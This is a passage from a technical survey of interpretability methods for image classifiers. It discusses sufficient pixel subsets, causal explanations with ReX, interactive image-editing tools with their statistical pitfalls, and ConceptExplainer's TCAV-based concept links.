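A network might be confident about these small subsets of pixels only because it handles unfamiliar images badly. To rule this out, Carter and colleagues trained new networks from scratch on the 5% subsets of the training images, with the correct labels, and tested them on the 5% subsets of new images. A new ResNet18 reached 95.0% accuracy, compared with 51% for one trained and tested on random 5% subsets.

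They conclude that the selected pixels are valid statistical patterns in the benchmark. Something in those pixels predicts the class even for photographs outside the training set, so training only for accuracy does not discourage a network from using it. On this view, the problem lies largely in the dataset, and a network that learns such patterns may fail on photographs from another source.

The ImageNet results support this less strongly. Inception v3 was 77.2% accurate on complete photographs, 71.4% when trained and tested on the selected 10% of pixels, and 64.5% with a random 10%. But the right class was among the model's top five predictions more often with the random pixels (85.4%) than with the selected ones (83.7%). Much of the accuracy on ImageNet is therefore possible without choosing particular pixels, since a tenth of them, spread evenly over a large photograph, still gives a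 coarse picture of it.

### How much the zeroed background contributes

The rival explanation is that the masked background contributes to the predictions. It seems to affect the original networks. On a second test set of 2,000 images, evenly divided among the ten classes, five ResNet20 networks each scored exactly 10.00% on random 5% subsets of the pixels. A network would get that score by giving every image the same label. If that is what happened, the networks default to one class when most of an image is zeroed, and the visible pixels have to overcome this missingness bias to produce any of the other nine labels. The background is the same in every image, so it cannot produce ten different labels by itself. But the visible pixels' effect may depend on the background's value, and Carter and colleagues used the same fill value throughout.

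Retraining addresses part of this objection. The new networks are trained on images with zeroed pixels, so their accuracy cannot result from the input being unfamiliar. The masked images must contain information about the class.

As with remove-and-retrain (ROAR), it doesn't follow that the original networks used that information. On the random subsets, the original ResNet18 scored 10% and the retrained one 51%, so a retrained network can exploit patterns that the original did not. The retrained networks also did badly on complete images, where the retrained ResNet18 scored 21%.

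Retraining also doesn't show whether the information in the masked image lies in the colours of the visible pixels or in their positions. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that, when the labels contain no noise, the choice of a single feature can be enough to encode the class. For example, a selection program could keep the first pixel for every aeroplane and the second for every ship. A new network could then predict the class from the position of the visible pixel, whatever its colour.

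The accuracy of networks trained on one another's subsets suggests that something like this may have happened. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 test images.

| Network trained | Complete images | 5% chosen with ResNet20 | 5% chosen with ResNet18 | 5% chosen with VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 94.9% | 92.1% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 92.5% | 94.9% | 92.6% |

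Carter and colleagues take these results as evidence that the patterns are not specific to one architecture. But ResNet20 did better on ResNet18's subsets than on complete photographs, even though the subsets lacked 95% of the pixels. The accuracy depends almost entirely on which network chose the pixels, rather than on which network learned from them. We would expect this if the pixels' positions, colours or both encoded the first network's prediction. Without training on such subsets, another ResNet18, trained on complete images from a different random start, classified only 25.8% of the first one's subsets correctly.

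*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* shows that pixel positions alone can reveal much about an image's class. A ResNet-18 given only the masks for CIFAR-10 images, with no colours, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for complete images. The masks came from Integrated Gradients and similar methods, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to SIS. When the researchers filled removed pixels with the average value, as Carter and colleagues did, a small network could identify the missing pixels almost perfectly. The paper therefore proposes replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the mask much harder to detect.

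Comparing selected pixels with random ones does not show whether the positions of the selected pixels reveal the class, because the positions of random pixels carry no information about it. Scores based on retraining do not reliably detect this problem either. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) proves that several such scores, including ROAR, fail to rank explanations that encode the label below those that do not. Training a network on the SIS masks alone would check for the problem directly, but Carter and colleagues did not do this. Their best evidence for hidden patterns in CIFAR-10 may be the 51% accuracy from random pixels, since it must come from the pixels' colours.

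### Ensembles and input dropout

Carter and colleagues tried two remedies and judged them partly by the size of the SIS, since people did better with larger subsets. The first was an ensemble, which averages the logits of several networks. An ensemble of five ResNet18 networks was 96.1% accurate and had larger subsets than any of the five alone. The second was input dropout, which sets a random fifth of the pixels to zero in both training and testing. This also enlarged the subsets. It lowered ResNet18's accuracy on normal images from 95.2% to 94.2%, but raised its accuracy on corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones, from 75.1% to 80.4%.

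The gain on corrupted images is useful whatever its cause, but the larger subsets are harder to interpret. An ensemble becomes confident only when the average logits are high, and a subset that makes one member confident rarely does the same for another. The ensemble may therefore need several meaningless subsets at once, which would make the combined subset larger but no more meaningful.

### A causal definition of an explanation

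Computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern gave sufficient pixel sets a formal basis in the theory of actual causality, which defines when one particular event causes another. Chockler and colleagues set out the resulting model. Each pixel i has a variable v_i, which is 1 if the pixel has its original value and 0 if it has the fill value. The output O is 1 if the classifier gives the partly masked image the same label as the complete one, and 0 otherwise. The model has depth two, since it consists only of the pixel variables and the output that depends on them. A set of pixels E is an explanation if it meets two conditions:

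- With every other pixel masked, making the pixels in E visible gives O = 1.
- No smaller set contained in E does the same.

If the classifier gives the fully masked image the right label, the explanation is the empty set. This shows explicitly that the definition depends on the fill value.

The model assumes that pixels do not cause one another. This holds for stored images, but the researchers warn that it may be inaccurate for networks designed to learn causes between concepts. The model describes what the network does with an input but not how, because it reduces all of the network's layers to a single step.

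Finding exact explanations is computationally intractable, so the team's program, ReX, approximates them. It splits the image at random into four rectangles, runs the network on the combinations of visible and masked rectangles, and subdivides those that preserve the label. A pixel's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains it. ReX estimates this value from 20 random starts, ranks the pixels by it, and adds them in that order until the original label returns. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, these sets covered 3.3% of the image on average, compared with 6.5% when the pixels were added in LIME's order.

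On another collection of photographs, 64% of the pixels in ReX's sets for ResNet-50 lay inside outlines that people had drawn around the objects. This does not contradict the border pixels found for Inception v3, because the network, dataset and threshold were all different. But the difference between the two results is another reason not to assume that classifiers in general rely mainly on border pixels.

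### Sufficient, necessary and complete sets

Kelly and Chockler extend the definition. A necessary explanation is a minimal set whose masking changes the label. A complete explanation is a minimal set that is both sufficient and necessary. The toy zebra classifier shows how they differ. To keep missingness bias out of the example, suppose that black regions no longer raise the crossword logit, which stays at 0. The label is then "zebra" whenever the zebra logit is positive.

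| Set of regions | Zebra logit, only these visible | Zebra logit, only these masked | Sufficient? | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 (stripes) | 2 | 3 | yes | no |
| x2 (stripes) | 2 | 3 | yes | no |
| x3 (grass) | −1 | 2 | no | no |
| x1 and x2 | 2 | −1 | yes | yes |
| x1 and x3 | 3 | 2 | yes | no |
| x2 and x3 | 3 | 2 | yes | no |
| all three | 3 | −2 | yes | yes |

There are two minimal sufficient sets, x1 and x2, which share no pixels. A program that stops at the first set it finds might report only x2. It would report the same set, with the same logit of 2, for the classifier 4 · x2 + x3 − 2, which does not depend on x1. So finding x2 does not show whether the network uses one patch of stripes or both. The complete explanation distinguishes the two classifiers, because it is x1 and x2 together for the first and x2 alone for the second.

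Under the original crossword rule, any two regions were sufficient but no single region was, so filling the removed pixels with black can by itself change which sets of regions are minimal.

Kelly and Chockler also identify adjustment pixels, which restore the original confidence. In the table, the two patches of stripes give a logit of 2, and adding the grass raises it to the original 3. Adjustment pixels can also lower confidence. In the washbasin photograph, a complete set gave ResNet-50 a confidence of 0.76, and the adjustment pixels brought it down to the original 0.6. Kelly and Chockler call a complete set 1-complete if it gives the same confidence as the whole image. The 1-complete set for the washbasin covered 82% of the photograph. Across three networks and three datasets, ReX needed about 4% of an image to preserve the label but about 53% to form a 1-complete set, so a tiny sufficient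 set can leave out much of what determines the network's confidence.

The label a classifier gives to what remains after a complete set is removed can also be informative. Without the complete set for "colobus", which included the muzzle, ResNet-50 labeled the image as a guenon, another monkey. For the washbasin, the label of the remainder was "toilet seat".

A stricter version of sufficiency requires the label to stay the same under every masking in a family. If that family includes every partial masking of the image, each sufficient set must share at least one pixel with each necessary set. Otherwise, an analyst could mask the necessary set while keeping the sufficient set visible, and the label would have to both change and stay the same. This version would also allow tests with several fill values, which Kelly and Chockler did not try.

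### Several sufficient sets in real photographs

Shitole and colleagues had already shown with grid-based searches that real photographs often have separate sufficient sets of pixels. ReX found four in a photograph of a starfish. In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023), Chockler, Kelly and Kroening describe a photograph of a tennis player that ResNet-50 labelled "racket". Two of the sets they found included part of the racket, and each gave a confidence of about 0.23. A third showed part of the player's shorts and gave 0.25. An analyst who had seen only one of the first two sets would have concluded that the network relied on the racket, the correct object.

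The network still predicts "racket" when everything except the shorts is masked. This does not prove that it ignored the racket in the complete photograph. Masking only the shorts, and then only the racket, would show whether either was necessary for the prediction.

### Minimal pixel sets in 15 networks

*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) uses ReX to compare 15 networks, three from each of five architectures, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. It analyses only the highest-ranked pixel set for each photograph. Inception, ResNet and ConvNext are convolutional, while ViT and EVA are vision transformers. The ranges below cover the three networks of each architecture, with accuracy measured on the 500 photographs that had labels.

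| Architecture | Average share of the image needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNext | 5.0–8.1% | 88.0–89.4% |
| EVA | 5.4–7.0% | 89.0–89.4% |
| ViT | 9.9–15.6% | 87.2–90.0% |
| ResNet | 13.4–14.4% | 82.8–84.2% |
| Inception | 23.0–25.0% | 80.0–84.0% |

The differences between architectures were statistically significant, as were those within every architecture except Inception. However, the networks also differed in size and training data, so architecture may not be the cause. Chockler and colleagues' results also suggest this, since their ViT needed 16.9% of an ImageNet photograph and their ResNet-50 only 3.3%, which reverses the order in the table.

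Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small sets may be a sign of overfitting, and they call large networks "myopic". Another possible explanation they give is that networks with small sets handle out-of-distribution inputs well, while Inception handles them badly. Because ReX masks with zeros, the size of a set depends on both how much evidence a network needs and how well it tolerates masked images, and the experiment cannot separate these two effects.

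The sets also lay in different places. The researchers measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the total size of both sets. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no shared pixels. The averages ranged from 0.30 for ConvNext and ViT down to 0.14 for EVA and Inception. The scores are low partly because the sets differ in size. A set covering 5.4% of an image and one covering 23% cannot score above 0.38, even if the larger contains the smaller. Two networks could also have the same several sufficient sets and still score 0 if ReX ranked a different one first for each. Giving each network the other's set would be a more direct test.

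Misclassified photographs needed slightly larger sets, by about 2.6% of the image. Carter and colleagues had found that misclassified images in CIFAR-10 needed smaller ones. The two studies used different networks, images and definitions of sufficiency. Carter and colleagues required a fixed level of confidence, whereas ReX requires only that the label rank first. Neither study establishes which difference explains the conflict, so the size of a set is not yet a reliable sign of error.

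In one error, the most accurate network of each architecture labelled a grey fox "hyena". The pixel sets covered the middle and rear of the body but not the tail, whose black stripe and tip help people recognise the species. The networks may still have taken the tail into account. *Don't be fooled* (2023) warns that explanations built around the predicted class can omit features that count against it, and a search for pixels that preserve the label "hyena" need not keep a fox's tail.

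A sufficient pixel set supports the claim that a particular network gives the label when it receives only those pixels and the rest of the image is replaced with a specific fill value. It does not establish that the network relied on those pixels when it classified the complete photograph.

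## Editing an image by hand and watching the prediction

ReX and similar programs choose pixels by their effect on the score, and they often return scattered fragments with no obvious meaning. A person can instead erase something meaningful and see the new scores within seconds. For example, an analyst can test whether the network needs the glove to recognise a baseball player by erasing the glove. If the label stays the same, they revise the hypothesis, perhaps to "either the glove or the ball is enough", and erase the ball as well.

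### Erasing objects in Interactive Classification

*Interactive Classification for Deep Learning Interpretation* (Cabrera, Hohman and colleagues, 2018) presents a browser-based tool for editing an image and seeing how the prediction changes. The user paints over part of a photograph, an inpainting program fills the gap, and the tool shows the five highest-scoring classes before and after the edit. It offers two small, fast networks, SqueezeNet and MobileNet, and two inpainting programs, Telea and PatchMatch, which are classical algorithms rather than neural networks.

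In one example, the label of a water bottle photograph changed to "concert" when the user removed a person. The network may have used the person to recognise the bottle, perhaps because people often hold bottles in photographs. Alternatively, the person may have been evidence against "concert", or the fill that replaced the person may have looked like a crowd or stage lights. Cabrera and colleagues give no scores for this example, so it is unclear whether the "water bottle" logit fell or the "concert" logit rose. Repeating the edit with the other inpainting program would help to show whether the fill was responsible.

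In another photograph, the user erased a baseball, a glove and a base, and the program replaced them with brown dirt. The network still recognised a baseball player, though its probabilities changed. The three objects together were therefore not necessary for the label in that photograph, but the network may still have used them. The uniform and the player's pose may have been enough without them, as the second patch of stripes was in the toy zebra classifier. The dirt may also have helped, because it is typical of a baseball field.

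The third example is a photograph of boats at a dock. When the user replaced some masts with sky, the label changed from "dock" to "ocean liner". The new label is wrong, but sensitivity to masts is not necessarily a flaw, because masts are reasonable evidence of small moored boats. Cabrera and colleagues do not report how many edits they tried before finding these examples.

### Changing skin tone and makeup with StyleGAN2

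Erasing an object cannot show whether a classifier responds to skin tone or makeup. For such attributes, Kirchler, Graf and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Requires Interactivity*, built an editor around StyleGAN2, a neural network that generates realistic images. StyleGAN2 makes a face from a list of numbers called a style, which it feeds into each of its layers. Broadly, the early layers determine the pose and shape of the face, and the later ones determine colours and fine detail. The editor works as follows:

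1. The program searches for the style that best reproduces a given photograph, which takes up to two minutes.
2. The user chooses reference faces that are similar in most ways but differ in the attribute of interest, such as makeup.
3. The user mixes the reference styles into some of the layers, which changes the face almost instantly.
4. The classifier scores the new faces, and the program sorts them by score.

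The researchers tried the editor on a ResNet-18 that distinguished smiling from non-smiling faces with 93.6% accuracy. Four heat-map methods highlighted mainly the mouth and partly the eyes, as most people would expect. Editing the images showed that other features also affected the prediction. For one face that the classifier was unsure about, darker skin and hair made it confidently predict "not smiling", while moderate makeup made it confidently predict "smiling", although the mouth hardly changed. On two other faces, closing an open mouth barely lowered the classifier's confidence that the person was smiling.

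A heat map shows which part of an image a classifier is sensitive to, but not which property of that part matters. If the map highlights a mouth, the classifier may be responding to its shape, its colour or both. The researchers suggest that the makeup effect came from the training data, a set of celebrity photographs. Women at public events may be more likely than other celebrities both to wear makeup and to smile.

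These results come from five faces, and the effects were inconsistent. One face that the classifier confidently labeled "smiling" kept that label with a darker skin tone, and makeup had the opposite effect on another face. The edits also changed more than the intended attribute. The darker version of the first face had slightly larger eyes, and skin tone is hard to separate from lighting. The experiment shows these edits can change the classifier's output, but it does not measure the average effect of skin tone or makeup.

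Kirchler and colleagues also tried automatic edits, which moved each face in a direction that a program had learned for "makeup". These edits also changed the face's shape and expression. Editing by hand has the advantage that a person can reject such images, but that person can also reject images that contradict a favourite hypothesis. The researchers acknowledge that confirmation bias may persist, and they did not test the tool in a user study.

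The tool is well suited to disproving simple rules, since one counterexample is enough. A classifier that distinguished oxeye daisies from Californian poppies seemed to rely mainly on colour. The researchers then generated a flower with a daisy's white petals and yellow centre but a poppy's form. The classifier labelled it a poppy with moderate confidence, so colour alone did not determine the label.

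Newer editors can follow written instructions. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) used two of them, FLUX.2 and Gemini Image, to test models that answer questions about pictures. The study accepted an edit only if it changed more than 10% of the pixels in the target area and less than 30% of those outside it. The second limit is loose, since an edit could alter more than a quarter of the rest of the picture and still pass. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) builds the classifier into the image generator, so that users can switch named concepts on and off. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) automates the cycle of hypothesis, edit and revision.

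### How people use interactive explanations

Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, studied how 24 people with varying knowledge of birds and machine learning used explanations of a bird classifier. There were three types of explanation. Heat maps coloured the important parts of the photograph, concept explanations gave scores to named features such as wings, and prototype explanations matched parts of the bird to parts of training images. Participants saw each type in a static version and with three kinds of interaction:

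- **Filtering:** a slider hid the less important parts of the explanation.
- **Overlays:** pointing at a part of the bird showed its name, or pointing at a name showed the part.
- **Counterfactuals:** six menus changed features of the bird, such as wing colour, and updated the prediction and the explanation.

Overlays made it significantly easier to match places in the image to named parts, and participants preferred them to both the static version and counterfactuals. Twelve participants said that filtering made the explanations less overwhelming. Twenty found counterfactuals useful for understanding the classifier's reasoning in general, and six used them to correct a misreading of the static concept explanation. But twelve found counterfactuals overwhelming, and eleven had trouble separating the effects of different edits. Six menus with two options each gave 2^6 = 64 possible images,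 and participants had only about two minutes for each explanation.

In 61 of 72 trials with counterfactuals, participants made one edit at a time and undid it before trying the next. Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that tools could enforce this. Enforcing it would make each effect easier to read but would also hide duplicated evidence, as in the toy zebra classifier. A tool could start with single edits and then offer selected pairs, since six features form only 15 pairs.

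Participants' ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between the static and interactive versions. The explanations were mock-ups, so the study is better evidence of how people use these tools than of whether they reach correct conclusions about a real classifier.

In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested people's conclusions about a classifier. They trained it on two kinds of artificial animal made of blocks and measured which attributes affected its output. One group of participants saw ordinary images sorted by the classifier's logit. Another saw generated images that gradually changed an animal to raise or lower the logit. Participants then judged which attributes the classifier used. The first group was right 80.8% of the time and the second 84.5%, not a significant difference.

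The generated images helped people discover that colour mattered (82% against 59%), but made them worse at recognising that the background did not matter (79% against 96%). The image generator had slightly changed the background along with the relevant attributes, and some participants took this as a sign that the background mattered. Participants looked at prepared images instead of making their own edits, so the result may not apply fully to live tools, but it does show that small unintended changes can mislead people.

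### The risk of testing many edits

A live tool makes each extra edit easy, so users may try dozens and remember the one that changed the label. Suppose an analyst tries 20 edits, and each has a 5% chance of flipping the label for irrelevant reasons. The chance of at least one such flip is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. With ten edits, it is about 40%.

A 5% chance of an irrelevant flip is realistic. Shifman and Weiss (2024) found in *Lost in Translation* that moving the frame of ImageNet photographs by a single pixel changed ResNet-50's label 5.5% of the time and that of DINOv2, a newer and more accurate network, 2.4% of the time. At these rates, the chance of at least one irrelevant flip in 20 edits is 68% for ResNet-50 and 38% for DINOv2. Inpainting an object is a different kind of edit, so its rate of irrelevant flips could be higher or lower.

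The calculation assumes the flips are independent, but 20 edits to one photograph usually are not. Some photographs are close to the boundary between two classes, and almost any edit can change their labels. Suppose a fifth of photographs are borderline, with a 25% chance of a flip per edit, and the rest never flip. The average chance per edit is still 5%, but the chance of at least one flip in 20 edits is about 20% for a random photograph and more than 99% for a borderline one. Borderline photographs are therefore especially likely to produce striking but misleading examples.

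Experiments with data charts suggest that free exploration often misleads people. In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues, 2018), participants explored artificial data whose true patterns the researchers knew, and over 60% of the insights participants reported were false. Sarma et al. (2024) contrast such results with a study in which people worked on specific tasks and got only about 20% of their answers wrong. The same problem arises whenever people look through many results for something interesting, including when they compare concepts between classes in tools such as ConceptExplainer, although neither figure is an error rate for image classifiers.

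### Predictions, control edits and fresh images

One remedy is to write down the expected result before making the edit. In *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery*, Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues (2023) asked some people to draw the relationship they expected before seeing a chart. Those people reached 21% more correct conclusions and made 12% fewer false discoveries than people who had not drawn their expectations first.

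A prediction about how an edit will affect a classifier should specify the direction of the change. In Sixt and colleagues' experiment, changing the shape of the blocks, which was related to the class, flipped 3.9% of the classifier's predictions, and bending the animal's body, which was unrelated, flipped 3.6%. But changing the shape tended to move the logit in a consistent direction, and bending did not. Predicting that rounder blocks will raise the logit is therefore a much better test than predicting that changing the blocks will have some effect.

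A second remedy is to make control edits. In the water bottle photograph, the analyst could use the same inpainting program to erase background regions of the same size as the person. If "concert" appears then too, the person's absence is probably not the reason. With 19 control regions that are otherwise comparable to the target region, an irrelevant target would have a 1 in 20 chance of producing the largest effect. Equal size alone does not make regions comparable, because plain sky is easier to fill convincingly than a crowd.

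The fill needs its own control because replacing a region can change the logit by chance. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, inpainted one region at a time and estimated how many of their findings were false. If a region has no real effect, replacing it should raise the logit as often as it lowers it, so the number of large rises indicates how many large falls are due to chance. For example, if the logit falls by at least 2 points for 20 regions and rises by at least 2 points for 3, the estimated share of false findings is (3 + 1)/20, or 20%.

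With a 20% limit, the method marked 72 of 222 hand-drawn regions as important to Inception v3. In a photograph of an airship, replacing the airship lowered the probability of the correct class from 0.970 to 0.052. But replacing a patch of sky also lowered it, to 0.811, and the method marked the sky as important. The fill looked unrealistic, and correcting for the number of tests does not fix problems caused by a bad edit.

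*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) compares the average change in logits from each candidate edit with the change from control edits known to be irrelevant. When the candidate edit replaces a background, for example, the control can swap in another background of the same type. The paper uses the Holm correction to allow for multiple tests. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the edit has no real effect. With 20 candidates and an overall error limit of 5%, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/20 = 0.0025, the next below 0.05/19, and so on. Alavi also checks a random sample of the edits for unintended changes to the object.

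A third remedy is to repeat the edit on new photographs, which the analyst should choose before seeing how the network responds to the edit. Rerunning the same edited image adds nothing, because the network will produce the same output. If an irrelevant edit flips 5% of labels, it will flip the labels of three or more out of ten independent photographs only about 1% of the time. A real effect may also fail to repeat if the new photographs contain other evidence for the class, so it helps to record the logits as well as the labels.

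Editing an image by hand supports the claim that a particular edit changes a classifier's output. It supports a claim about the edited object or attribute only if the effect was predicted in advance, is larger than the effect of matched control edits, and appears again on new images.

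## Linking concepts across classes in ConceptExplainer

ConceptExplainer, a visual tool that Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) built for people without expertise in deep learning, can suggest features that a classifier may use for more than one class. It cuts photographs into patches, groups patches that a network represents alike, and draws a line between two classes when their patches fall into the same group. This can help analysts who edit photographs by hand, because they have to think of what to edit. Few people would think to check whether a classifier uses the same feature for zebras and for lionfish, a striped tropical fish. The researchers demonstrated the tool on ImageNet and GoogLeNet, a 22-layer convolutional network that was already several years old.

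### From photographs to concepts

The tool combines two earlier methods. Automated concept-based explanation (ACE), which Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, finds the concepts. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* by Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), scores their influence on a class. With the default settings, the steps are:

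1. Sample 50 photographs of each class.
2. Cut each photograph into segments three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces. Large pieces tend to capture objects and their parts, and small ones textures. This gives up to 7,250 segments per class.
3. Resize each segment to the size of a full photograph, run the network on it and record the activations at a layer called mixed4c, about halfway through GoogLeNet.
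4. Divide the segments of each class into ten clusters with similar activations. Each cluster is a concept.
5. For each concept, train 20 simple classifiers to separate its segments from 20 random sets of other images. Each classifier yields a concept vector.
6. Compute a TCAV score for each vector, average the 20 scores, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ significantly from 0.5.
7. Cluster the remaining concepts from all the classes together.

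Huang and colleagues ran this on 143 randomly chosen classes and obtained 1,211 concepts. Ten concepts per class would have given 1,430, so the filtering presumably removed about 15%.

Ghorbani and colleagues had checked whether people could understand the concepts that ACE found in Inception-V3. Thirty participants saw sets of six image segments and picked the one that did not belong. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for concepts that people had assembled. When participants described a concept in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym.

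However, the clusters do not always match human categories. ACE split the surface of the sea into three concepts (wavy, calm and shiny) with similarly high scores. Step 3 can also distort the clusters. Ghorbani and colleagues filled the space around each segment with grey, so two segments might be clustered together partly because they have similar outlines.

### What a TCAV score measures

The classifier in step 5 draws a flat boundary between the activations of the concept's segments and those of the random images. The concept vector, v, is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the concept's side. Let a(x) be the activations that image x produces at the chosen layer, and let h be the part of the network that turns those activations into the logit of one class. The sensitivity of that logit to the concept is

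S(x) = limit, as ε approaches 0, of [h(a(x) + ε · v) − h(a(x))] / ε

This is the rate at which the logit changes as the activations start to move towards the concept. The TCAV score is then

TCAV score = (number of images of the class with S(x) > 0) / (number of images of the class)

If S(x) is positive for 41 of 50 zebra photographs, the score is 41/50 = 0.82. A small move towards the concept would raise the logit for almost every image when the score is near 1, and for almost none when it is near 0. A score of 0.5 means the concept has no consistent direction of influence.

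Kim and colleagues point out that the score depends only on the sign of S(x). It would be 0.82 whether the 41 positive values were all 0.01 or all 10. The score can also be high when the average effect is negative. If the 41 positive values are 0.1 each and the nine negative ones are −1 each, the score is still 0.82, but the values add up to 4.1 − 9 = −4.9.

The toy zebra classifier shows the same limit if we treat the brightness of its three regions as activations. Brightening both stripe patches together raises the zebra logit at a rate of 4/√2, or about 2.8, and brightening the grass raises it at a rate of 1. Both rates are positive, so stripes and grass would each score 1 on a set of such images, even though removing the stripes lowers the logit four times as much as removing the grass.

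The sensitivity also measures the effect of only an extremely small change. If a photograph already contains as much stripe evidence as the network can use, adding slightly more would not change the logit, but removing all the stripes might lower it sharply. Finally, the calculation shifts the activations rather than the image, and there may be no photograph that would produce the shifted activations.

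Kim and colleagues compared TCAV with an approximate ground truth. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, and varied how often the caption named the wrong thing. When tested on photographs without captions, all four still recognised cabs well, so they must have relied mainly on the picture, and TCAV gave the picture a higher score than the caption. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the training captions became less reliable, and the picture's TCAV score rose too. Fifty people used heat maps to judge whether the networks relied more on the picture or the caption, and were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The experiment is good evidence that TCAV can distinguish two very different cues, but most concepts in a photograph are harder to separate than a picture and its caption.

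Any set of images, even a random one, produces a concept vector. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues typically trained 500 vectors per concept, against different random images, and tested whether the average score differed from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but this test eliminated it. Huang and colleagues used 20 vectors and a significance threshold of 0.01. At that threshold, about 14 of 1,430 concepts would pass by chance if none had any influence, so most of the 1,211 concepts that passed probably have an influence with a consistent sign, though it could still be tiny.

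### What a link between two classes means

After step 7, the definition of a link is simple:

link(A, B) = 1 if concepts A and B are in the same cluster, and 0 otherwise

Two concepts are either linked or not, with no degrees of linkage. The user chooses one of two clustering methods and the number of clusters. By default, the tool uses the number with the best silhouette score, which measures how much closer items are to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster.

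Changing the number of clusters can create or remove a link. Suppose we place four concepts on a line according to how the network represents them, with zebra stripes at 0, lionfish stripes at 3, tiger stripes at 4 and grass at 10. With two clusters, the best division puts all the stripes together and grass by itself, so zebra and lionfish are linked. With three clusters, zebra stripes get their own cluster and the link disappears, although the network is the same.

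Changing the layer can have a similar effect. Ghorbani and colleagues note that earlier layers are better for comparing textures and colours, and later ones for comparing objects. Stripes on a zebra and on a fish might therefore share a cluster at mixed4c but not near the end of the network, where the activations may depend more on the animal.

Some links would also appear by chance. The 143 classes have about eight concepts each. If the concepts of two classes fell at random into 20 equally large clusters, the classes would share 2.3 clusters on average. Real concepts do not fall at random, but the calculation shows that a few links between two classes mean little by themselves. An analyst should check whether the two classes have more links than randomly chosen pairs do, and look at the patches to see what they have in common.

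A link also does not depend on the TCAV scores of the two concepts, as long as both pass the filter. The same visual pattern can raise the logit of one class and lower that of another.

### Stripes in zebras and lionfish

Huang and colleagues illustrate the tool with three stories about a fictional user. In one, he opens a cluster of influential concepts and sees that the top two, one from zebra and one from lionfish, both look like stripes. Several links connect the classes, mainly through stripe patterns. The three highest-scoring zebra concepts are all stripes, while desert and grassland score lower. He also finds a photograph that GoogLeNet labelled "llama", in which the zebras appear very small and most of the patches show grass and sky. The researchers conclude that GoogLeNet has learned to recognise zebras and lionfish by their stripes.

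The scores make it plausible that stripes raise both the zebra and lionfish logits, and the link shows that GoogLeNet represents the two sets of patches similarly. But we don't know how large either effect is, or whether the later layers use the same feature for both animals. Those layers might respond to black and white bands in zebras and to the fan of spines in lionfish.

Ghorbani and colleagues came closer to a causal test with Inception-V3. They placed patches from a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of 100 classes, including zebra, the network classified more than 80% of these images correctly, and for more than half of the classes it classified over 40% correctly. Guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time. The network also recognised lionfish from patches in some of the images. This sufficiency test shows that the network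 can recognise some classes without the shape of the whole animal. However, each image contained patches from its own class, so the test does not show that zebra stripes would help the network recognise a lionfish.

They also removed concepts from 1,000 photographs in order of importance. Removing the top five changed the network's label for more than 80% of the photographs it had classified correctly. But cutting out segments leaves gaps, so missingness bias may explain part of this effect.

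To test the explanation of GoogLeNet's behavior, an analyst could repaint the animals in new photographs with a plain coat, keep their outlines and shading, and record both logits. If the explanation is right, the zebra logit should fall for zebras and the lionfish logit for lionfish, and both should fall more than they do after equally large edits to the background. Painting zebra stripes on a plain fish would test whether the zebra pattern also raises the lionfish logit. Even if both edits change the logits as expected, the two classes could rely on separate internal features, which the analyst could check by switching off the supposedly shared feature inside the network. For the llama mistake, enlarging the zebras within the photograph would show whether their size was the cause.

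### Tigers with the label "tiger cat"

In the second story, the user compares "tiger" with "tiger cat", a kind of domestic cat. GoogLeNet classified 11 photographs from the "tiger cat" class as "tiger". He looks at them and finds that all 11 do show tigers, so the ImageNet labels were wrong.

This is the most certain of the three findings because anyone can check it by looking at the photographs. It doesn't depend on TCAV or on links, although concepts can help people notice the problem. One participant in the user study wondered why a tiger cat concept contained tiger stripes, then realised that some of the photographs showed tigers.

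The explanation of the concept scores is less certain. Most tiger cat concepts had scores below 0.5, and tiger stripes had the lowest. Huang and colleagues suggest that the stripes did not count in favour of "tiger cat" because the tigers in the mislabelled photographs were too small for the network to detect the pattern easily. That might explain a neutral score, but the score was consistently negative, so the network probably does respond to the pattern. A simpler explanation is that tiger stripes are evidence for "tiger" and against "tiger cat".

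To test this, the analyst would first correct the labels, because the wrong ones affect both the concepts and the photographs used for scoring. The analyst could then recompute the scores and edit photographs of real tiger cats to give them a tiger's orange and black stripes. If the simpler explanation is right, the tiger cat logit should fall, and the tiger logit may rise. To test the idea about size, the analyst could crop the tiger photographs so that the animals fill the frame, and check whether the logits change.

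### Windows and wheels in seven vehicle classes

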